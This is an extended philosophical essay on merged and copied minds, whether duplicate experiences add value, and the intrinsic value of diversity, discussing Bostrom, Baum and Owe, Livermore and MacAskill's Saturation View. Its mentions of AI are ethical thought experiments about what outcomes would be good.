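Danaher defended merging again in a debate with the philosopher Sven Nyholm, *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (2021), in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*. Nyholm mostly sets aside doubts about the technology and asks about concepts and values. He brings in an individualist theory of meaning in life, which holds that a meaningful life has to be somebody's own. If such a theory is right, it isn't enough for a collective to contain pleasure and produce valuable things.

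Fusion may also be what the American philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that we can't rationally evaluate until we have had it. Someone who has never shared another person's mind may be unable to imagine what it is like, and may want different things afterwards. This counts about equally against confident enthusiasm and confident horror. Trying partial fusion first would help only if it is a good guide to complete fusion, and a partly merged couple might be satisfied just because merging had changed them.

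*When Two Become One* (2024) considers what merging could do to patients. One hypothetical couple wear bands of electrodes that recognise patterns for "yes", "no" and "I love you", and each hears the other's message in a copy of the other's voice. They also stimulate each other's brains to relieve low moods. The most extreme cases are pairs whose minds have completely merged. The dangers include losing one's identity and mental privacy, and being psychologically dominated by one's partner. Doctors can deal with many such cases using ordinary medical ethics, as long as they can still tell what is in each patient's interest. Advance instructions may not help much, because the person who signed them may no longer be a separate patient.

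Domination is a problem for the argument from intimacy. If one partner's wishes gradually replace the other's, the two may come to agree completely, and this could feel to them just like a successful union. We therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether two people have merged or one has absorbed the other.

Accounts of how committees and teams act also don't settle who is responsible for what a linked pair does. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues argue in *Merging Minds* that such accounts don't accurately describe the relationships that brain-to-brain links would create, and propose judging these relationships along several dimensions.

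### Two people and one taste

The best-known candidates for partly joined minds are Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 and joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay signals from the senses. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk based on a project with the philosopher Luke Roelofs, Sebo says the twins report that they can see through each other's eyes and think each other's thoughts. They can also switch between individual and joint control of some of their limbs. In 2011 the journalist Susan Dominus reported that Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't. Their family found this out when Tatiana, who wasn't eating any, tried to scrape it off her own tongue.

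Most of this evidence comes from the twins, their family and journalists, not from published experiments. It also doesn't establish what the twins share. When Krista eats ketchup, both girls may share a single taste, or each may have her own similar taste. If there are two tastes, the twins have an extraordinary means of communication but their minds don't overlap. In either case they appear to be two people, since one enjoys the ketchup and the other wants to get rid of it. And because they grew up connected, we can't tell from their case what would happen if two adults joined their brains.

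If minds can overlap, welfare is hard to add up. Suppose you and a friend share the sensations of your left hand and nothing else. Someone hits the hand with a hammer, and each of you suffers 10 units of pain. Two strangers are each suffering 6 units of unshared pain. A doctor has enough painkiller to treat the hand or the strangers, but not both.

| How we count | You and your friend | The two strangers | Who should get the painkiller |
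|---|---|---|---|
| Each pain once | 10 | 12 | The strangers |
| Each pain once for everyone who feels it | 20 | 12 | You and your friend |

Counting the shared pain once seems unfair to you and your friend, who are both suffering more than either stranger. But counting sufferers has strange results in other cases. You would still be conscious if you lost any one of your cells, so some philosophers think that the rest of you, without that cell, is already a conscious subject, and that each of us is many overlapping subjects who share nearly all their experiences. A large man would then contain more subjects than a small one, so hitting his hand would be far worse, which hardly anybody believes.

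Sebo is inclined to count a shared state once but to pay attention to its further effects in each mind. He and Roelofs have developed this into an answer to both cases. Much of what makes a pain bad may lie in how it affects the rest of a person's mind, as the same taste of ketchup may be part of a pleasant experience for Krista and an unpleasant one for Tatiana. Suppose that *s* of your 10 units belong to the bare sensation, which you share, and the rest to your own fear and distress, which you don't. Your friend's 10 units divide in the same way. The total is then

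*s* + 2(10 − *s*) = 20 − *s*.

If the bare sensation accounts for 2 units, the total is 18, and the doctor should treat the hand. The strangers would come first only if *s* were greater than 8. The many subjects inside one body share almost everything, so we can count the pain roughly once.

This is a neat solution if unpleasantness depends on the rest of the mind. Some people enjoy frightening films or exhausting climbs, which gives that idea some support. The pain of a severe burn is harder to explain this way, because it seems bad whatever else is going on. Defenders of Sebo and Roelofs's view can reply that such pain tends strongly to spoil the rest of our experience, and that a person with enough training might feel it and not mind.

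If each experience counts only once, we could reduce the total pain of two patients who need the same agonising operation by temporarily merging them into one stream of consciousness. By the same reasoning, merging two people at a wonderful concert would reduce the total enjoyment, unless the merged mind enjoyed the music much more than either of them did. Sebo thinks connecting minds could intensify pleasure, or use up capacity that would otherwise have produced it. Someone who cares only about the total would therefore want minds to be more separate during good experiences than during bad ones.

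In a hive mind with conscious members, the whole might also feel differently from its parts. If it had only two members, it could hardly be happy while both were miserable. With a million members, each might contribute so little that the whole could be happy even if every one of them was suffering. Aristotle thought that a city couldn't be happy unless some of its parts were, but he meant a city with no experience of its own.

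Sebo also thinks that people with connected minds still owe each other the respect we owe to others, as long as they keep separate beliefs, values and intentions. He had argued in *The Just Soul* that this applies even to your day self and your night self. If only one of them wants to drink, they should look for a compromise, with restraint as a last resort. Likewise, if a partly joined couple disagreed about having an operation, neither could treat the dispute as mere indecision.

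### Two brains in the same state

We can ask how much experience remains when two minds merge, and how much we add by making an exact copy of a mind. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines two brains in identical conscious states. According to the thesis he calls Duplication, there are two experiences that feel exactly the same, while according to Unification there is only one, produced by both brains. Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification he had found.

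Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by asking what would follow if it were false. If a brain is in severe pain and we make an exact copy, Unification implies that we have caused no more pain. Torturing someone would then be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of their resulting brain state existed somewhere else. If the universe is infinite, random processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so on Unification nothing we did could add to the world's pain or pleasure.

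He also makes an argument about evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers have faulty instruments, so every possible reading of the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang will occur somewhere. We trust our measurement of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero because, if that is the true temperature, observers who get 2.7 vastly outnumber those who get 3.1. On Unification, a million identical experiences of reading "2.7" count as one. Mistaken readings would then be as common as accurate ones, and a measurement would be no evidence of the true temperature.

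Bostrom adds that it would be very odd if your brain began to produce experience at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stopped two minutes later because it had entered one that another brain had already been in. Duplication implies that two matching streams of experience exist throughout Zuboff's exchange of brain parts, whichever brain we say ends up where.

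In a 2008 online discussion of the paper, Bruno called the argument about an infinite universe "wishful thinking", because a theory could make ethics pointless and still be true. He thought that ethics could survive because some histories are rarer than others. His complaint would be fair if the question were only about some hidden physical fact, but Bostrom suggests that part of what Duplication means may lie in its implications for ethics and evidence. If he is right, those implications are relevant to whether we should accept it.

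Bostrom also argues that the number of experiences needn't be whole. He imagines taking a computer that runs a conscious mind and splitting every wire lengthwise with a sheet of insulation, so that two computers run the same program side by side. If the insulation leaks, letting signals through with some probability, there seems to be no exact amount of leakage at which one experience becomes two. Similarly, a computer with unreliable parts might support 0.85 of an experience. This would feel no fainter than a whole experience, but there would be less of it, as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two people suffer the same pain. If this is right, experiences that are identical in quality can be numerically distinct to varying degrees.

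### The value of another copy

Duplication implies that a second happy copy is a second happy experience. It doesn't follow that the second is worth as much as the first. Wei Dai raises this problem in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a post on LessWrong. Suppose that you and everyone else live in a simulation, and that a hundred identical copies are running in different places. The organisation that runs them is short of money and has two options:

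- It can keep one copy going and shut down the other 99.
- It can gamble, with a 1% chance of keeping all hundred copies and a 99% chance of losing them all.

The expected number of surviving copies is one in both cases, since 1% of 100 is 1. Anyone who values each copy equally should be indifferent, but Dai prefers the safe option and guesses that most people would too. He thinks extra copies of us add little as long as one lives on.

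One commenter attributed the preference to ordinary caution about risk. Another replied that people are cautious about money because their first hundred dollars do more for them than their last hundred. Explaining caution about copies the same way would require assuming that later copies are worth less, which is the claim in dispute. A different commenter asked us to suppose that someone else is certain to keep another fifty copies running, which makes indifference between the two options seem more reasonable. This suggests that people most want the world they know not to disappear altogether.

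Another comment gives a simpler test. There are nine identical copies of Bob and one Alice, and eight of the ten must die. The commenter thinks we should obviously keep Alice and one Bob, because losing her would mean losing someone unlike the others. But the Bobs could object that this lowers each one's chance of living to about 11%, from the 20% he would have if we chose the survivors at random. Whether that is unfair depends on whether a Bob who is about to die can regard another Bob's survival as his own. The Bobs lose very little if he can, but otherwise we are asking them to accept a greater risk of death because they resemble somebody else.

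The American blogger Scott Alexander used the idea to explain evil in "Answer to Job", a 2015 short story. Job asks why God didn't make a perfectly happy world. God says that he did, and then created others. A second world exactly like the perfect one would add nothing, because it would be the same world. So he also created every other world in which good outweighs evil, and Job's is one of the worse ones.

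The story combines Unification with the old principle of plenitude, and it gives a clearer reason than Aquinas did for creating inferior things, which is that they differ from the better things that already exist. But Job could ask why God didn't make other perfectly happy worlds, each with one leaf in a different place, instead of worlds with suffering like his. God could answer that he made all of those too, and that Job's world is still worth having. If God had to choose between them, he would need the stronger claim that near-copies, not only exact copies, add less value. And if exact copies of a happy world add nothing good, we should expect exact copies of a miserable world to add nothing bad, which was Bostrom's reason for rejecting Unification.

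### The best moment, repeated

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, described a future in which a powerful AI has every human value except boredom. The AI works out which experience is best, takes the stars apart for materials and fills the universe with minds having that experience over and over. Yudkowsky thought the experience might be well worth having once, but that such a future would have lost nearly everything of value.

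This future contains an enormous number of separate minds but lacks variety. Yudkowsky's example is stronger than Leibniz's thousand copies of Virgil, because nobody in it is bored and every mind is enjoying itself. But its inhabitants also have no friends, make no choices and never learn anything. To find out how much of the loss is due to repetition, we can imagine that each of them has a long, full human life, with friends and projects, and suppose only that distant people are living exactly the same life. Most of us would probably still find this future disappointing, but much less terrible.

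Some of his readers objected that an intelligent system would need something like boredom anyway, because a system that keeps doing the same thing stops discovering better ones. But once the AI was confident that it had found the best experience, it would have no reason to keep exploring, so the usefulness of exploring doesn't explain why we should want variety to continue.

People might also avoid boredom by removing the capacity for it. A contributor to *Against Against Boredom*, a LessWrong discussion, replies that this would improve our feelings but not our well-being, and that it would be better to make the world more interesting, just as we can prevent pain without making people unable to feel it. Someone who thinks well-being consists of good feelings will reject the distinction between the two, but may still think that repeating the same good feeling eventually stops making a life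 better.

The philosopher Ben Bramble holds a view of this kind. He is a hedonist, and hedonists usually measure a life by the intensity and duration of its pleasures. *Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo 2020) starts from this version. The British philosopher Roger Crisp had shown an awkward consequence of it with a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster that feels a faint, unchanging pleasure for as long as you like. If Haydn's life contains a million units of pleasure and the oyster enjoys 10 units a year, the oyster catches up after 100,000 years, and from then on it has had the better life by this measure.

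Bramble avoids this result by arguing that purely repeated pleasures, which feel no different from earlier ones, add nothing to the value of a life. On this view, the oyster gets all its benefit very early on. This is plausible for the oyster but less so for morning coffee, since many people think their thousandth cup still does them some good. Bramble can reply that no two cups feel exactly alike, but the more weight we give to tiny differences, the easier it is for the oyster to start catching up again. Pain is a more troubling case, because a prisoner who goes through exactly the same agony every day seems to be worse off with each day. If repeated pleasures add no value but repeated pains still make a life worse, we need to know why.

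Bramble's claim is about repetition within one life, so it doesn't imply that a second Haydn would be worthless. Each Haydn would hear his quartets for the first time, and each would have a very good life. To conclude that the second adds nothing to the world, we would have to treat the world as one long life in which a single subject has everyone's pleasures and might tire of them.

His view even gives people with similar tastes a reason not to merge. If a thousand of them hear the same quartet in the same way, each gains a new pleasure. If they had merged beforehand, the merged mind would gain that pleasure only once, and the next 999 performances would benefit it only if it heard something new in them.

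## Diversity of species, cultures and experiences, since 1985

As biologists watched species disappear, the American biologist Michael Soulé helped found conservation biology with a 1985 paper that listed the values behind the field. Livermore quotes two of them, that "diversity of organisms is good" and that "biotic diversity has intrinsic value". Countries that joined the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity used similar language, declaring themselves conscious "of the intrinsic value of biological diversity", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Environmental Ethics*. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the convention.

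Many species have no minds, so we can't infer from these declarations whether minds should differ. But the declarations led philosophers to ask what is bad about losing a kind of thing, and much of what they said also applies to cultures and kinds of experience.

### What an extinction takes away

Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, writes that ecologists no longer think ecosystems are so delicate that they need every species to avoid collapse. Several species often play the same role, and many others are inedible, remote or unknown to science. If biodiversity matters only for its uses, much of it may not matter at all.

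Morrow also separates the value of biodiversity from the value of each species. Suppose that wolves vanish from one valley but thrive in the next. The first valley becomes less diverse, although no species has gone extinct. If this is bad in itself, the reason must be something other than the loss of a species.

The American philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1986 that the value of diversity can't explain why some environmentalists regard any extinction as a serious loss, since a world with millions of species has hardly any less variety after losing one. Baum and Owe accept this but reply that it shows only that something else matters too, perhaps each species for its own sake. Sober's argument can be taken further. If variety were all we cared about, a laboratory could make up for a lost species of frog by releasing a new one just as different from other species. Most people who wanted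 to save the frog would probably find this poor compensation. Their concern seems closer to Cohen's bias towards keeping the valuable things that already exist.

Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, asks why we worry about the panda when we don't regret the extinction of the dinosaurs. About 99.9% of all species that have ever lived are extinct. People who value variety can reply, fairly convincingly, that new kinds of animal eventually took the dinosaurs' place, whereas species are now dying out faster than new ones evolve. On this view, an extinction is bad only when it leaves the world less varied.

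Heyd discusses a view on which the value of diversity depends on people's interest in it. On this view, biodiversity had no value before there were humans and will have none after them, just as the treasures of the Louvre would have no value in a world without people. The comparison works better for mosses than for lynxes, because a lynx's life can go well or badly for the lynx whether or not anybody is interested. But this shows only that each lynx matters. We would need a further argument to show that a mix of lynxes and otters is better than the same number of equally contented lynxes.

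There might also be too much diversity. The philosopher Katie McShane imagined a world with so many kinds of living things, so different from one another, that nature has hardly any unity or cohesion. Baum and Owe reply that this would be bad because ecosystems would stop working, so the objection concerns the effects of diversity and not its intrinsic value. Their reply holds if cohesion matters only as a means, but Leibniz and Nozick would say that cohesion is half of what makes a varied world good.

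### The assimilation machine

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Levy imagined a machine that painlessly turns members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority culture. Everyone enters it willingly. In his example, Inuit people become English-speaking liberals, and they may be better off because they gain the advantages of belonging to the dominant culture. Nobody dies or merges with anyone else, so the machine reduces variety without reducing the number of minds.

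Levy thinks it would still be bad for the minority culture to disappear in this way, and Baum and Owe agree. But Levy follows Sober in arguing that the value of diversity isn't enough to explain why, since a world with thousands of cultures would still be very varied without one of them.

We can test this by imagining the machine in reverse, giving a few thousand willing members of the majority an entirely new culture with its own language, songs and cooking. The world gains about as much variety as it lost in Levy's case, but few people would feel any urgency about switching the machine on. If the loss bothers us much more than the missed gain, we are probably attached to the cultures that exist and care less about how many there are. History may also affect our reaction to Levy's case. Governments forced Inuit and Aboriginal children to give up their languages, so it is easy to forget that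 nobody in the example is under pressure.

It can be hard to find anyone for whom the loss of a culture is bad. Heyd gives the example of Yiddish newspapers in America. The first generation of Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe had an interest in them, but their children grew up reading English and had no use for them. If the disappearance of a Yiddish-speaking way of life was still bad, it was bad without being bad for those children. People who think every loss must be a loss to somebody will be reluctant to accept this.

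The legal scholar Patrick Shin argued in 2009 that racial diversity has no intrinsic value because it matters only in some settings. It may matter in a school, but it would be absurd to care whether armed bank robbers or their hostages were racially diverse. Baum and Owe aren't persuaded that diversity has no value in the robbery. Shin's example is weaker than it looks, because during a robbery we also wouldn't care whether the bank had a beautiful ceiling. Lesser values are easy to overlook when people may be about to die. Mathieu Bouville observed that we could make prisons more diverse by locking up more women, but this shows only that other considerations can outweigh diversity, which hardly anyone denies.

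Shin might still be right about race but wrong about minds. Two robbers of different races may have led more similar lives than two of the same race. To someone who values differences between minds, race matters only as far as it affects what people think and experience.

### A capsule, a box and a genie

Baum and Owe devised three thought experiments to separate the value of diversity from the things that usually come with it. In the first, which adapts Moore's isolation test, the universe is about to end and we can save three objects in a capsule that will last forever. Baum and Owe would save a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three cups, even though nobody will ever use or look at them. They also think the second cup would add less value than the first, and the third less still.

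But perhaps we would value these because they would be the last remains of human civilisation, as people value Napoleon's hat. Baum and Owe therefore replace them with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, which can exist only inside the capsule. We know nothing about them except that they differ. Baum and Owe would still choose one of each, and would hope for one of each even if a random process filled the capsule.

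The invented objects have no history, but our ignorance of them creates another problem. Suppose that each kind has an even chance of being worth 10 points and an even chance of being worth nothing, independently of the other two. The results are then:

| Contents | Average value | Chance that everything is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Three blarghs | 15 | 1 in 2 |
| One of each | 15 | 1 in 8 |

A cautious person would prefer the mixed set even if they didn't care about diversity. Filling the capsule at random doesn't rule out this explanation, because a cautious person would still hope for the safer contents.

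In a better version, there are three people in the capsule, and their lives will be equally good whoever else is there. This is the clearest of Baum and Owe's tests for our purposes, because it holds constant both the number of minds and how well each life goes. They favour the more diverse group, even if all the candidates are Shin's bank robbers. They are much less sure about the case where all three people must be in excruciating pain. They tentatively think it would be better for everyone to have the same kind of pain, because it may be bad for another kind to exist.

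In the second experiment, a box makes whatever we put into it as diverse as possible and changes nothing else. Baum and Owe are drawn both to the view that more diversity is always better and to the view that there is a happy medium, but on balance they prefer the first. They suspect that a happy medium appeals to us because too much variety disrupts real ecosystems and societies, because we are thinking of works of art, or because our minds can't take in anything so complicated.

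If humanity went into the box, everyone might come out with one shared language and a second language that nobody else spoke. That would give the most second languages possible, but the pattern would be monotonous because each would have exactly one speaker. Baum and Owe want variety in the overall pattern too. Offered a hundred things, they would choose something like 80 to 90 kinds rather than a hundred, so that some kinds had several members and others only one. Stirling's formula gives the opposite ranking because it scores balanced populations higher. A hundred wholly different things score 0.495, while seventy single things and ten sets of three score 0.492. The scores are close, but people who agree on maximising diversity can still disagree about which population is most diverse.

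The box also seems unlikely to change only diversity. To give everyone a new second language, it would have to remove the ones people already speak, along with much of what they remember and care about. It would do to every culture what Levy's machine does to one. Someone could therefore refuse to use the box because they value existing people and cultures, and still think diversity is good.

In the third thought experiment, a genie offers to rearrange the whole cosmos in whatever way is morally best. Baum and Owe took the idea from debates about whether a very powerful AI might one day do something similar. If well-being is what matters, the best plan might be to repeat everywhere whichever arrangement of matter produces the most of it. The cosmos would then have a great deal of well-being but very little diversity.

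The two authors disagree here about how much weight to give diversity. One would maximise the other values first and use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give it a small weight of its own. Suppose that the tiled cosmos contains 100 units of well-being and a varied one contains 97. The second author would choose the varied cosmos if its diversity was worth more than 3 units. The first would have to choose the tiled one, even if the varied one contained 99.9. Since exact ties are presumably rare, the first author's view would almost never affect what we should do, although it does imply that diversity has some value.

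### A planet nobody will visit

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel applies the test to another world in his blog post *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026). He had read a draft paper in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that moral diversity is useful, because a society achieves more when its members care intensely about different things. Schwitzgebel thinks moral diversity is also good for its own sake, because diversity in general is.

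Schwitzgebel asks what we would hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy, which we will never see or affect. He expects that most people would prefer life there to bare rock, and reefs and rainforests, or alien versions of them, to nothing but microbes. He thinks they would also want some of the creatures to make art, play games and wonder about the stars, and to have different values and ideas instead of all agreeing. He denies that the planet's beauty explains these preferences, since beauty requires a spectator, at least an imaginary one. He admits, "I have not argued for this." He has only described the planet vividly, hoping that his readers already agree.

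The early steps don't test diversity very well. A planet with rainforests has more living things than one with microbes, probably more consciousness, and certainly more complexity, so people could prefer it for any of these reasons. Only the last step keeps the same sort of creature and varies how alike they are. Even there, distance removes only the benefits that diversity would have for *us*. The inhabitants would still find one another more interesting and learn from their disagreements. To remove those benefits too, we could imagine two such planets with equally numerous, happy and successful inhabitants, who are all alike on one planet and varied on the other. People would probably still prefer the varied planet, but their preference would be weaker and less certain.

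Schwitzgebel gives two reasons to welcome variety in moral views as well as in other things. Many moral questions have no single best answer, and a person's moral values, whether a farmer's or an athlete's, can't be neatly separated from the rest of their life. A reader replied that if there is a right answer about whether to divert a runaway trolley, it is odd to hope that some people get it wrong. Schwitzgebel limits his claim to reasonable disagreement and says that Nazis aren't welcome. This limit is sensible, but it means that he values variety only among acceptable moral views, much as Chisholm's principle concerned only variety among good things.

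The philosopher Walter Veit objected that the thought experiment shows only what people like. Even if everyone would hope for the varied planet, it wouldn't follow that variety has value independent of anyone valuing it. We may be projecting our preferences onto the world, as David Hume thought we do in moral judgement. Schwitzgebel partly concedes this, since he offers the preference as a starting point rather than a proof.

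Veit's objection applies to every claim about intrinsic value, including the claim that suffering is bad. Baum and Owe give a similar answer to the philosopher George Sher, who dismissed the intrinsic value of diversity as a matter of taste. They say we would have to give up much of moral philosophy if we couldn't rely on such intuitions. But some intuitions are easier to explain away than others. Variety has usually been useful to human beings, who do better with several sources of food and several kinds of skill, so we might well feel drawn to it even where it does no good. We can explain our dislike of pain in a similar way, but people in pain have further evidence that it is bad, because they can feel it. People who don't know or mind that others are like them can't feel the sameness of their planet in this way.

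Morrow tries to avoid the dispute with a weak definition, on which something has intrinsic value if it is valuable, or people value it, for reasons other than its uses. She argues that many people value biodiversity in this way, that it reflects well on them, and that it would be unfair to leave their view out of public decisions. She adds that treating something valuable as worthless is a moral mistake, while the reverse may only waste money. This last argument is doubtful, because the money might have paid for someone's medicine. The rest of her case is stronger, but it is about how a society should make decisions when its members hold different values, and doesn't settle whether Schwitzgebel's planet would really be better.

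Surveys are the way to find out how many people value diversity for itself. Morrow cites a survey of conservation biologists, international declarations, and her own conversations with students and acquaintances as evidence that many people believe biodiversity has intrinsic value. But a biologist who agrees with this may be thinking of tigers rather than the variety to which tigers contribute. A good survey would have people choose the better of two populations that are equally large and happy but differ in diversity. It would also need to cover several kinds of diversity, because the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues found in 2003 that moral diversity differs from other kinds.

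### Copied colonies

Livermore values diversity but still judges outcomes by what conscious beings experience. He calls his view *heteric* welfarism, from the Greek word for "different". On this view, the value of an outcome depends on how good people's experiences are, how fairly well-being is spread among them and how varied the experiences are. Rainforests and languages matter only through their effect on somebody's experience. He compares his view to the belief that it is good for there to be more happy people, but he wants happiness to extend to more kinds of life as well.

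His main argument is a case he calls Copied Colonies. A society sends ships full of frozen embryos to distant stars. Robots will raise the first generation, and each ship will then be home to about a million people for as long as its star lasts. The society has two options:

- Under the Identical Plan, it chooses one set of a million embryos and splits them, so that every ship starts with the same million people.
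- Under the Unique Plan, each ship has its own million. This is harder to do, so there will be fewer ships.

One practical reason to prefer the Unique Plan is that a disease or political disaster that destroyed one identical colony might destroy them all. Livermore removes this reason by stipulating that the Identical Plan can be expected to produce more surviving colonies even after we allow for this risk, and even if we are quite cautious. Colonists might also feel that their projects were pointless if they knew that people elsewhere were doing the same things, so he stipulates that they know and don't mind. Someone could still object that they *ought* to mind, and that their lives are worse whether they realise it or not. Livermore excludes this objection by measuring well-being by the colonists' pleasures or actual preferences. He also keeps the distribution of well-being the same. The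 remaining choice is between more well-being under the Identical Plan and more variety under the Unique Plan.

This is a fairer test than Yudkowsky's universe of one repeated moment, since every colonist has friends, makes choices and lives among a million different people. But Livermore assumes that the colonies stay extremely similar for a very long time, which is unlikely. Real twins brought up apart differ in many ways, and small accidents would add up over generations. If the colonies diverged, the Identical Plan would lose much less variety. If they didn't, we might suspect that something was controlling the colonists, although Livermore says they are as free as we are. That suspicion could explain some of people's discomfort with the plan.

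Livermore doesn't say how many more colonies the Identical Plan would produce, and the number matters. Choosing 100 unique colonies over 101 identical ones means a million fewer good lives, while choosing them over 200 identical ones means a hundred million fewer. Variety could justify the first loss but not the second. He rejects the idea that diversity should only break ties, so on his theory variety must sometimes outweigh well-being, which conflicts with Pareto. Of Baum and Owe, one would always take the extra colonies and the other would give up only a few of them.

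### How far apart two lives are

Heteric welfarism needs a measure of variety to compare outcomes. Livermore suggests an index that the American economist Martin Weitzman published in 1992. As Livermore describes it, we start with any member of a set, find the member nearest to it, and write down the distance between them. Then we find the remaining member nearest to either of those two, write down that distance, and continue until we have included every member. The sum of the distances is the diversity of the set.

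Take three experiences, with distances on a scale from 0 to 10. Two people are listening to slightly different performances of a string quartet, at a distance of 1 from each other. A third is swimming in a cold lake, at a distance of 10 from both. If we start with one listener, the other is nearest and adds 1. The swimmer then adds 10, so the total is 11. Starting with the swimmer gives 10 and then 1, which is the same. Stirling's formula, with an equal share for each experience, behaves rather differently:

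| Experiences | Weitzman's index | Stirling's formula |
|---|---|---|
| One quartet and the swim | 10 | 2.50 |
| Two similar quartets and the swim | 11 | 2.33 |
| Two identical quartets and the swim | 10 | 2.22 |
| A quartet, a proof and the swim, each 10 from the others | 20 | 3.33 |

In Stirling's formula, the second listener lowers the score because listening now takes up a larger share of the total. Someone who wanted to maximise this score would have a reason to regret her existence, however much she enjoyed the music. In Weitzman's index, she adds 1 to the score, or nothing if she is an exact copy of the first listener. Weitzman's index seems much closer to what people mean when they say that variety is good, but it has the opposite weakness of ignoring balance. A billion identical listeners and one swimmer score 10, the same as half a billion of each.

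Both measures depend on the distances we put into them. For species, biologists can use the time since two of them last shared an ancestor. For experiences, Livermore thinks we can at least rank some cases, since a horse's experiences are closer to another horse's than to a cat's, and closer to a cat's than to an octopus's. He also suggests treating each life as a distribution over possible experiences and using a standard statistical measure of how much two distributions differ. Heyd doubts that we can measure diversity without first deciding which differences matter. He says that one supermarket may stock more kinds of soup while another has more brands of fewer kinds, and that we can't tell from the soup alone which offers more variety. The statistical measure doesn't remove this problem, because we must still choose which features of experience to include.

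We also have to decide whether experiences or whole lives should differ. Livermore explains this with three people in two worlds, using letters that we replace here with activities. In one world, Abe gardens, plays chess and sings once each, Betty gardens once and plays chess twice, and Caleb gardens once and sings twice. In the other, all three people garden, play chess and sing once each. Both worlds contain each activity three times, so their experiences are equally varied. But everyone in the second world has the same life, so its diversity is zero if we compare lives.

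Livermore prefers to compare lives, mainly because it is hard to say where one experience ends and the next begins. A merged mind has only one life, so valuing variety between lives gives a reason to keep minds separate. But that reason depends on lives being easier to count than experiences, and he doesn't argue that variety between lives is better in itself than variety within one. Comparing lives also favours the world in which Betty and Caleb never do one of the three activities, although most people would probably like to try all of them.

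### Predators, medicine and unusual pain

Heteric welfarism gives a reason to save a species if its members experience the world in a way that nothing else does, but not to save a rare orchid unless it affects some creature's experience. It also implies that we lost something when the Neanderthals died out, and that we lose something when a language disappears along with the way of life around it. Unlike most conservationists, Livermore has no special attachment to existing species. He thinks the value of variety is a reason to welcome new kinds of experience from revived species, synthetic organisms or conscious AI systems, though the risks may be a stronger reason not to create them.

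Livermore's view of wild animals is more controversial. He imagines a programme that would limit their numbers with contraceptives, feed predators on vegetarian food and give them toys to chase. Even if it prevented suffering more cheaply than improving conditions on farms, he says we might have a reason to oppose it, because half-tamed animals would probably have less varied lives. As in Aquinas's example of the lion and the ass, the variety is a property of the whole, while the harm falls on the animal that is eaten. Livermore doesn't count the prey's terror as a contribution to valuable variety, so his argument must assume that the richness of the rest of wild life is worth what the prey suffer.

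If all variety of experience counted as good, we could improve the world by making someone suffer in a new way. Livermore avoids this by counting variety only among positive experiences. He also rejects the idea, which Baum and Owe tentatively believe, that varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. A thousand people with the same migraine are as badly off as a thousand with different but equally bad pains. This seems right, but it raises the question of why the same isn't true of a thousand equally good lives. Livermore answers that well-being and suffering are very different, and that treating them alike needs as much justification as treating them differently.

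Valuing variety can also conflict with treating people as equals. Suppose we have only enough medicine to save either a hundred members of a small group with a rare culture or a hundred members of a large and uniform one. If diversity matters, we have a reason to save the small group, and the others could fairly complain that they will die because their group is large and uniform. Livermore thinks equal respect may be important enough to rule this reason out. He is more willing to let diversity count when the scarce treatment is for infertility, because the choice then mainly affects who comes into existence. But the couples in the larger group want children just as much and could make a milder version of the same complaint.

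## The Saturation View of 2026 and the objections to it

Livermore's theory counts both welfare and variety but leaves open how much of one is worth how much of the other. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, has proposed a single formula that covers both. He developed it with the philosopher Christian Tarsney and set it out in a draft, Forethought's *The Saturation View* (April 2026). MacAskill calls the draft a first stab and expects the paper he and Tarsney are writing to differ from it. That paper doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

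### Why most theories prefer copies

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone leads an excellent life, but they differ enormously in their bodies, personalities, interests and achievements, and some are slightly better off than others. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is the better world. But Pareto and Anonymity, which almost every theory of population ethics accepts, imply the opposite. Three people are enough to show this:

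| World | Lives | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | A gardener, a sailor and a judge | 10, 9, 8 |
| Variety* | The same gardener, sailor and judge | 10, 10, 10 |
| Homogeneity | Three copies of the gardener | 10, 10, 10 |

1. In Variety*, the sailor and the judge are better off than in Variety and nobody is worse off. By Pareto, Variety* is better than Variety.
2. Variety* and Homogeneity have the same number of people at each welfare level. By Anonymity, they are equally good.
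3. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

Anyone who prefers Variety must reject at least one of the two principles, Pareto and Anonymity. MacAskill keeps a restricted version of each, which applies only when the kinds of life stay the same. The judge in Variety* is still a judge, so restricted Pareto allows the first step. The proof fails at the second step, because restricted Anonymity doesn't apply when copies of the gardener replace the sailor and the judge.

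Nobody has yet had to choose between such worlds, and institutions that made people more alike have usually made them less happy too. Digital minds, if they are possible, would make the choice real. A future civilisation could search for the design that produces the most welfare per unit of resources, then make as many perfect copies as its computers allowed. Any theory based only on welfare levels would imply that the civilisation should do this, which MacAskill calls the Monoculture Problem. One reader asked whether several kinds of mind might be equally efficient. This is possible but unlikely, and five kinds of life repeated for ever would still be a monoculture.

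The physicist Adrian Kent had described the same incentive nine years earlier in *Replication Ethics* (2017). He imagines that Alice, Bob and several others are dying at 21, and that we can scan their brains and let them live on inside isolated computers. Their new lives would be equally good, and nobody outside would ever observe them. Suppose each scan costs 100 and running each life costs 1. With a budget of 1,100, we could run Alice's life a thousand times, or give ten different people one life each. If every run is worth the same, we should run Alice's life a thousand times.

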